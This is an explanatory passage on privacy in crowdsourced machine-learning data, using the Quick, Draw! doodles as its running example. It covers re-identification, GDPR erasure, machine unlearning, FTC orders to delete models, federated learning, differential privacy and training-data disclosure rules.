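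Drawing and handwriting can also reveal signs of illness, which are more sensitive. Drotár and colleagues (2016) recorded 37 people with Parkinson's disease and 38 without it as they drew a spiral and wrote on a tablet that measured pen pressure. A classifier distinguished the two groups with 81.3% accuracy, correctly identifying 87.4% of the patients and 80.9% of the others. If 1% of an app's users had the disease, a classifier with the same error rates would flag about 1,980 of every 10,000 users, of whom only 87 would be patients. These flags would be useless for diagnosis, but an insurer or advertiser might use them anyway.

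The raw Quick, Draw! data is detailed enough that it is fair to ask whether it could reveal a Parkinson's tremor. In the sample on Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Quick, Draw!*, many points are about 16 milliseconds apart, or roughly 60 a second, while a Parkinson's tremor typically has four to six cycles a second. But the files don't record pen pressure, and most drawings last about ten seconds. The risk is much greater in a drawing app that stores months of strokes under a named account.

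Removing the timing would deal with most of this, and Google's simplified files omit it. But the same sample shows that a drawing has the same key_id in the raw and simplified versions, so anyone can look up the missing timing in the raw version. An operator that publishes a reduced version should give its drawings new identifiers and keep the detailed version private.

Voice recordings and face photos are much easier to trace to a person than drawings. In 2020 Desplanques and colleagues reported an equal error rate of 0.87% on a standard test of telling speakers apart when they say different things. In 2018 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that the best face-recognition programs missed fewer than 0.2% of the matches in a database of 12 million people. The Illinois biometric privacy act reflects this difference by covering voiceprints and scans of face geometry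 but not writing samples, though it also excludes photographs. EU law gives biometric data special protection when an operator processes it to identify people.

Operators can collect personal data by accident. A birdsong app may record a conversation, and a plant photo may show a neighbour's face or carry the exact coordinates of somebody's garden. The easiest approach is to cut out the speech, blur the face and round off the location before storing anything.

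### Open release and confidential sharing

Google released about 50 million of the drawings under the Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence, which the licensor cannot revoke. The licence does not cover the privacy rights of the people who drew them.

Google could take down its own files, but it no longer controls the drawings. Hugging Face has a full copy of the dataset, and nobody knows how many private copies exist. TensorFlow's catalogue of datasets lets programmers load it with a one-line command, and Google's page lists 38 projects that use it.

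In its notice to players, Google promised to share their drawings publicly to help machine learning research. When it released the drawings, it also invited artists and developers to use them, offering them "for anyone to play with", which goes slightly beyond that purpose. It is less clear whether every player saw this notice. The wording quoted by Pera and colleagues describes a dataset that Google is already sharing, but the game opened in November 2016 and the drawings were not released until 2017. Some of the players whose drawings are in the dataset may therefore have read a different notice.

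Pera and colleagues got their 2.6 billion drawings under a non-disclosure agreement. They write that Google's team collected the data "with informed consent, in accordance with Google's terms and privacy policy". In research with human participants, informed consent usually means that people know what the study is about and that they can withdraw. Players had a sentence about machine learning and a set of general terms, but the study was about how concepts differ between cultures. "Notice" would therefore be more accurate than "consent", though any harm to players is hard to see.

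Confidential sharing exposes the players less, since only one team gets the drawings. But it makes the research harder to check, because other scientists can get only the much smaller public sample. The EDPB warns against relying on the agreement alone, because a contract is not a legal prohibition and the parties can revise or ignore it. The agreement should only supplement technical protection such as removing identifiers.

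| Form of sharing | Who gets the contributions | What the operator can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Open licence | anyone | only its own copy |
| Non-disclosure agreement | a named team | the team's copy, if the agreement provides for it |
| Analysis on the operator's own servers | approved researchers, who take away only results | all access |
| Statistics or a trained model | nobody directly | little, but there is less to leak |

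Letting researchers work on the operator's servers suits most academic questions, but it is more work for the operator, who has to run the system and check what researchers export.

### Deleting a record

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people ask an operator to erase their personal data on several grounds, such as when they have withdrawn the consent the operator relied on. The operator normally has a month to respond. It must also tell anyone it gave the data to about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If it made the data public, it must take reasonable steps to pass the request on to others processing the data.

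An operator can delete a person's drawings only if it can find them, and someone who played Quick, Draw! without an account has no way to show which drawings are theirs. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, an operator that cannot identify a person need not collect more data just to be able to, but it must act if the person supplies information that identifies the records. An app without accounts could make this work by showing each contributor a random code and storing it with the contribution. Anyone who later enters the code could delete the contribution without giving a name. The operator would have to leave the codes out of published files, because they would show which drawings came from the same person.

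Contributions end up in more places than the main database. An operator that follows the earlier advice on retraining also has backups, a permanent set of checked examples, a test set and at least one old model ready to restore. A deletion has to reach all of them. The simplest method is to keep a list of deleted identifiers, apply it whenever the operator restores or trains anything, and set an expiry date for old models.

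### Why a model is harder to clean

Deleting a drawing from the database does nothing to a network that has already trained on it. Training changes the network's numbers in small steps:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla\ell(z_t;\theta_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the numbers before step $t$, $z_t$ for the example used in that step, $\ell$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Suppose a player's duck was example 5,000. It shifted the numbers slightly, so the network reacted a little differently to example 5,001, and to every example after that. Subtracting the duck's own step at the end would leave all these later effects in place.

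The sure way to remove the duck is to retrain from scratch without it. This is quite practical for a recogniser as small as Nguyen's, because an operator that retrains from scratch for each release can leave out whatever people have deleted since the last one.

For larger models, Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing the training data into parts, training a separate network on each and combining their predictions by vote. With ten parts, deleting one contribution means retraining only one network, a tenth of the work. This advantage shrinks when requests arrive together, since ten random deletions would affect 6.5 of the ten networks on average. In their tests the method was 4.63 and 2.45 times faster than full retraining on two simpler datasets, but only 1.36 times faster on ImageNet photos. Each network also learns from less data, which hurts rare categories most. A species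 with 20 photos would have about two in each part.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model instead of retraining it from scratch. For example, an operator can briefly train the model to do worse on the deleted examples, then repair the damage by training on other examples. In a 2023 competition, nearly 1,200 teams tried to make a model that estimated people's ages from face photos forget some of those people. Triantafillou and colleagues (2024) report that the best entries beat earlier methods. However, the organisers had to compare the entries with models retrained without the deleted photos, and an operator that can retrain its model this way does not need approximate unlearning.

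Without such a comparison, a model can seem to have forgotten more than it has. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that language models kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget after unlearning with methods designed to preserve general ability. When the same models were compressed by storing each number less precisely, a routine step before release, the share rose to 83%. These figures do not carry over to a doodle recogniser, which stores far less of its training data, but it is also hard to check what a recogniser has forgotten. An operator should not promise contributors that it can remove their influence unless it retrains the model.

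### When the model itself is personal data

The risk to contributors depends on what somebody could extract from the model. Nobody is likely to recover a particular drawing from a network trained on 140,000 drawings of ducks. In 2015, however, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart recovered recognisable faces from a face-recognition model using only a person's name and access to the model. Each category in that model was one person, whereas the same attack on a plant recogniser would produce something like a typical orchid.

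An attacker can also guess whether a given photo was in the training set, because models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. This hardly matters for a photo of a dandelion, but in an app that recognises skin diseases it could reveal that someone had sought a diagnosis.

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. Under the opinion, regulators should accept a claim of anonymity only if it is very unlikely, for every person in the training data, that someone could extract their data directly from the model or that the model's answers would reveal it. Regulators should judge case by case and consider who can access the model, since anyone can attack a public model but only employees can attack an internal one.

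If an operator trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order it to erase part of the dataset or, in serious cases, the whole dataset or the model itself. They are supposed to weigh the harm done and whether retraining would be enough. According to the opinion, if the model really is anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect its later use. Critics could fairly object that this lets an operator benefit from data it had no right to, but the opinion partly addresses this by leaving regulators free to penalise the training itself.

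### Orders to delete recordings and models

American regulators have sometimes gone further by requiring companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, whose photo-storage app had kept photos from closed accounts and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The company had to delete the photos from closed accounts and the models it had developed with users' pictures. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar order in 2022 over a diet app for children, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid did so in 2023 over face recognition in its shops.

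The case against Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, ended differently. The government charged that Amazon had kept children's recordings longer than necessary, failed to delete them when parents asked, and misled users about deletion. In its advice to businesses, the FTC explained that the recordings were a valuable training set because children speak differently from adults. An official said in the FTC's announcement that the law does not let companies keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms".

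Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, as reported in Fox Business' *Amazon agrees to $25M settlement over Alexa unlawfully storing children's voice recordings*, without admitting or denying the charges. The terms are in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023). Amazon has to:

- find children's profiles that nobody has used for 18 months, and delete their data within 90 days unless a parent asks to keep it or the child starts using the profile again;
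- delete voice recordings, transcripts and location data when users ask;
- never use deleted data to create or improve a model or other product.

The Alexa order does not limit Amazon's use of any model it built before it processed the deletion. If Amazon trained a speech recogniser on a child's recordings in May and deleted them in June, it can keep using the recogniser. It could apparently also build the next version from the old one's weights, which would preserve the recordings' influence. The Everalbum order did require the company to delete models, so "the FTC made them delete it" may or may not include the models trained on the data.

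### Training on the device

An operator has much less to delete or leak if it never receives the contributions. In federated learning, phones train on their own data and return only changes to the model. The operator averages the changes from many phones, sends out the updated model and repeats the cycle.

The changes can reveal something about the data, since a large change in the numbers for "camel" suggests that somebody drew camels. Operators therefore often use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of the changes from many phones. The finished model may still have memorised something unusual that one person contributed, and differential privacy limits this risk.

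The idea is to add enough randomness that nobody can tell from the result whether a particular person took part. Suppose an operator wants to know how many players think of a telephone as an old handset, without learning any one player's answer. Each player's phone secretly tosses a coin. On heads it reports the true answer. On tails it tosses again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who thinks of a handset says "yes" 75% of the time, and someone who doesn't says it 25% of the time. If 350 of 1,000 phones report "yes", the true share $p$ follows from

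$$0.25 + 0.5\,p = 0.35, \qquad p = 0.20.$$

A single "yes" proves little, because a player whose true answer is "yes" is only three times as likely to give it as one whose true answer is "no". This privacy makes the estimate of 20% less precise, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if everyone had answered directly.

The general definition requires that for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one person, and any set of possible results $S$,

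$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta,$$

where $M$ is the randomised procedure and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. In the coin example $\delta$ is zero and $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 3, so $\varepsilon$ is about 1.1. To train a model this way, the operator caps the size of each phone's change and adds random noise to the total. If the cap is 1 and the noise typically about 5, one phone's contribution disappears in the noise, while 10,000 phones that agree still come through clearly.

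Google uses differential privacy to train the models that predict the next word in Gboard, its phone keyboard. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported that Google had released more than 20 of these models and would require differential privacy for all later ones. The guarantee covers everything one device contributes, not just one message. Converted to the definition above, with $\delta$ at one in ten billion, it corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of roughly 4.5 to 16. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ then ranges from about 90 to several million, so the formal guarantee is weak. Real attacks usually reveal far less than this worst-case bound allows, but an operator that advertises differential privacy should publish its $\varepsilon$.

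Quick, Draw! could train its model on users' phones without collecting their drawings, because the prompt word already labels each drawing and the network can be small. But the operator could not then find the saws that people drew for "see saw", remove obscene drawings or build a test set from the same data. A plant app could hardly train this way, because other users have to see each photo to vote on the species.

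The noise added in private training also hides rare cases, since it is meant to make any one contributor's data hardly matter. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) found that private training lowers accuracy most for groups with few examples. The model would probably first stop recognizing a species that three people have photographed, or a style of power outlet from a small country.

### Keeping less and borrowing more

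Most operators can reduce the risk with simpler measures. They can discard the IP address once they have the country, store the day instead of the exact time, and delete raw strokes after each training run while keeping a checked sample. Storing only small images retains even less information but lowers accuracy, as Nguyen found with coarse images. An operator that deletes its training data can't relabel it or investigate a fault later, so it should decide what it needs for testing before it sets a deletion deadline.

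Some operators don't need to collect much, because volunteers have already built a public collection. In Mozilla's Common Voice, which began in 2017, people read sentences aloud and others listen and vote on whether each recording matches the text. By March 2024 it had about 31,000 hours of speech in 124 languages, in the public domain. Contributors come to donate their voices, so they know much better than a player does what they are giving. But a public voice collection is as hard to recall as the doodles and much easier to trace to people. Mozilla asks those who download the recordings to agree not to try to identify the speakers, but the EDPB does not want anyone to rely on such contractual promises alone.

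### What operators have to disclose

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template for the summary has a section on user data, where companies must state whether they trained on people's interactions with their products. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025. In California, a law in force since January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to post a description of their training data, including whether it contains personal information.

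Neither duty covers a typical recognition model, such as a doodle or plant recogniser, because it is not a general-purpose model and does not generate anything. If an operator also used the same drawings to train a public image generator, the California law could apply to that generator.

The GDPR requires the operator of a recogniser to tell people why it collects their personal data, who will receive the data, and how long it will keep the data or how it decides that. In the United States, the amended children's privacy rule requires operators to publish a written retention policy that gives the purpose of collecting the data, the business need for keeping it and a time for deletion. An operator could go further and list each released model with the dates of the contributions used to train it. A contributor who deletes a photo could then see which models had already been trained on it.
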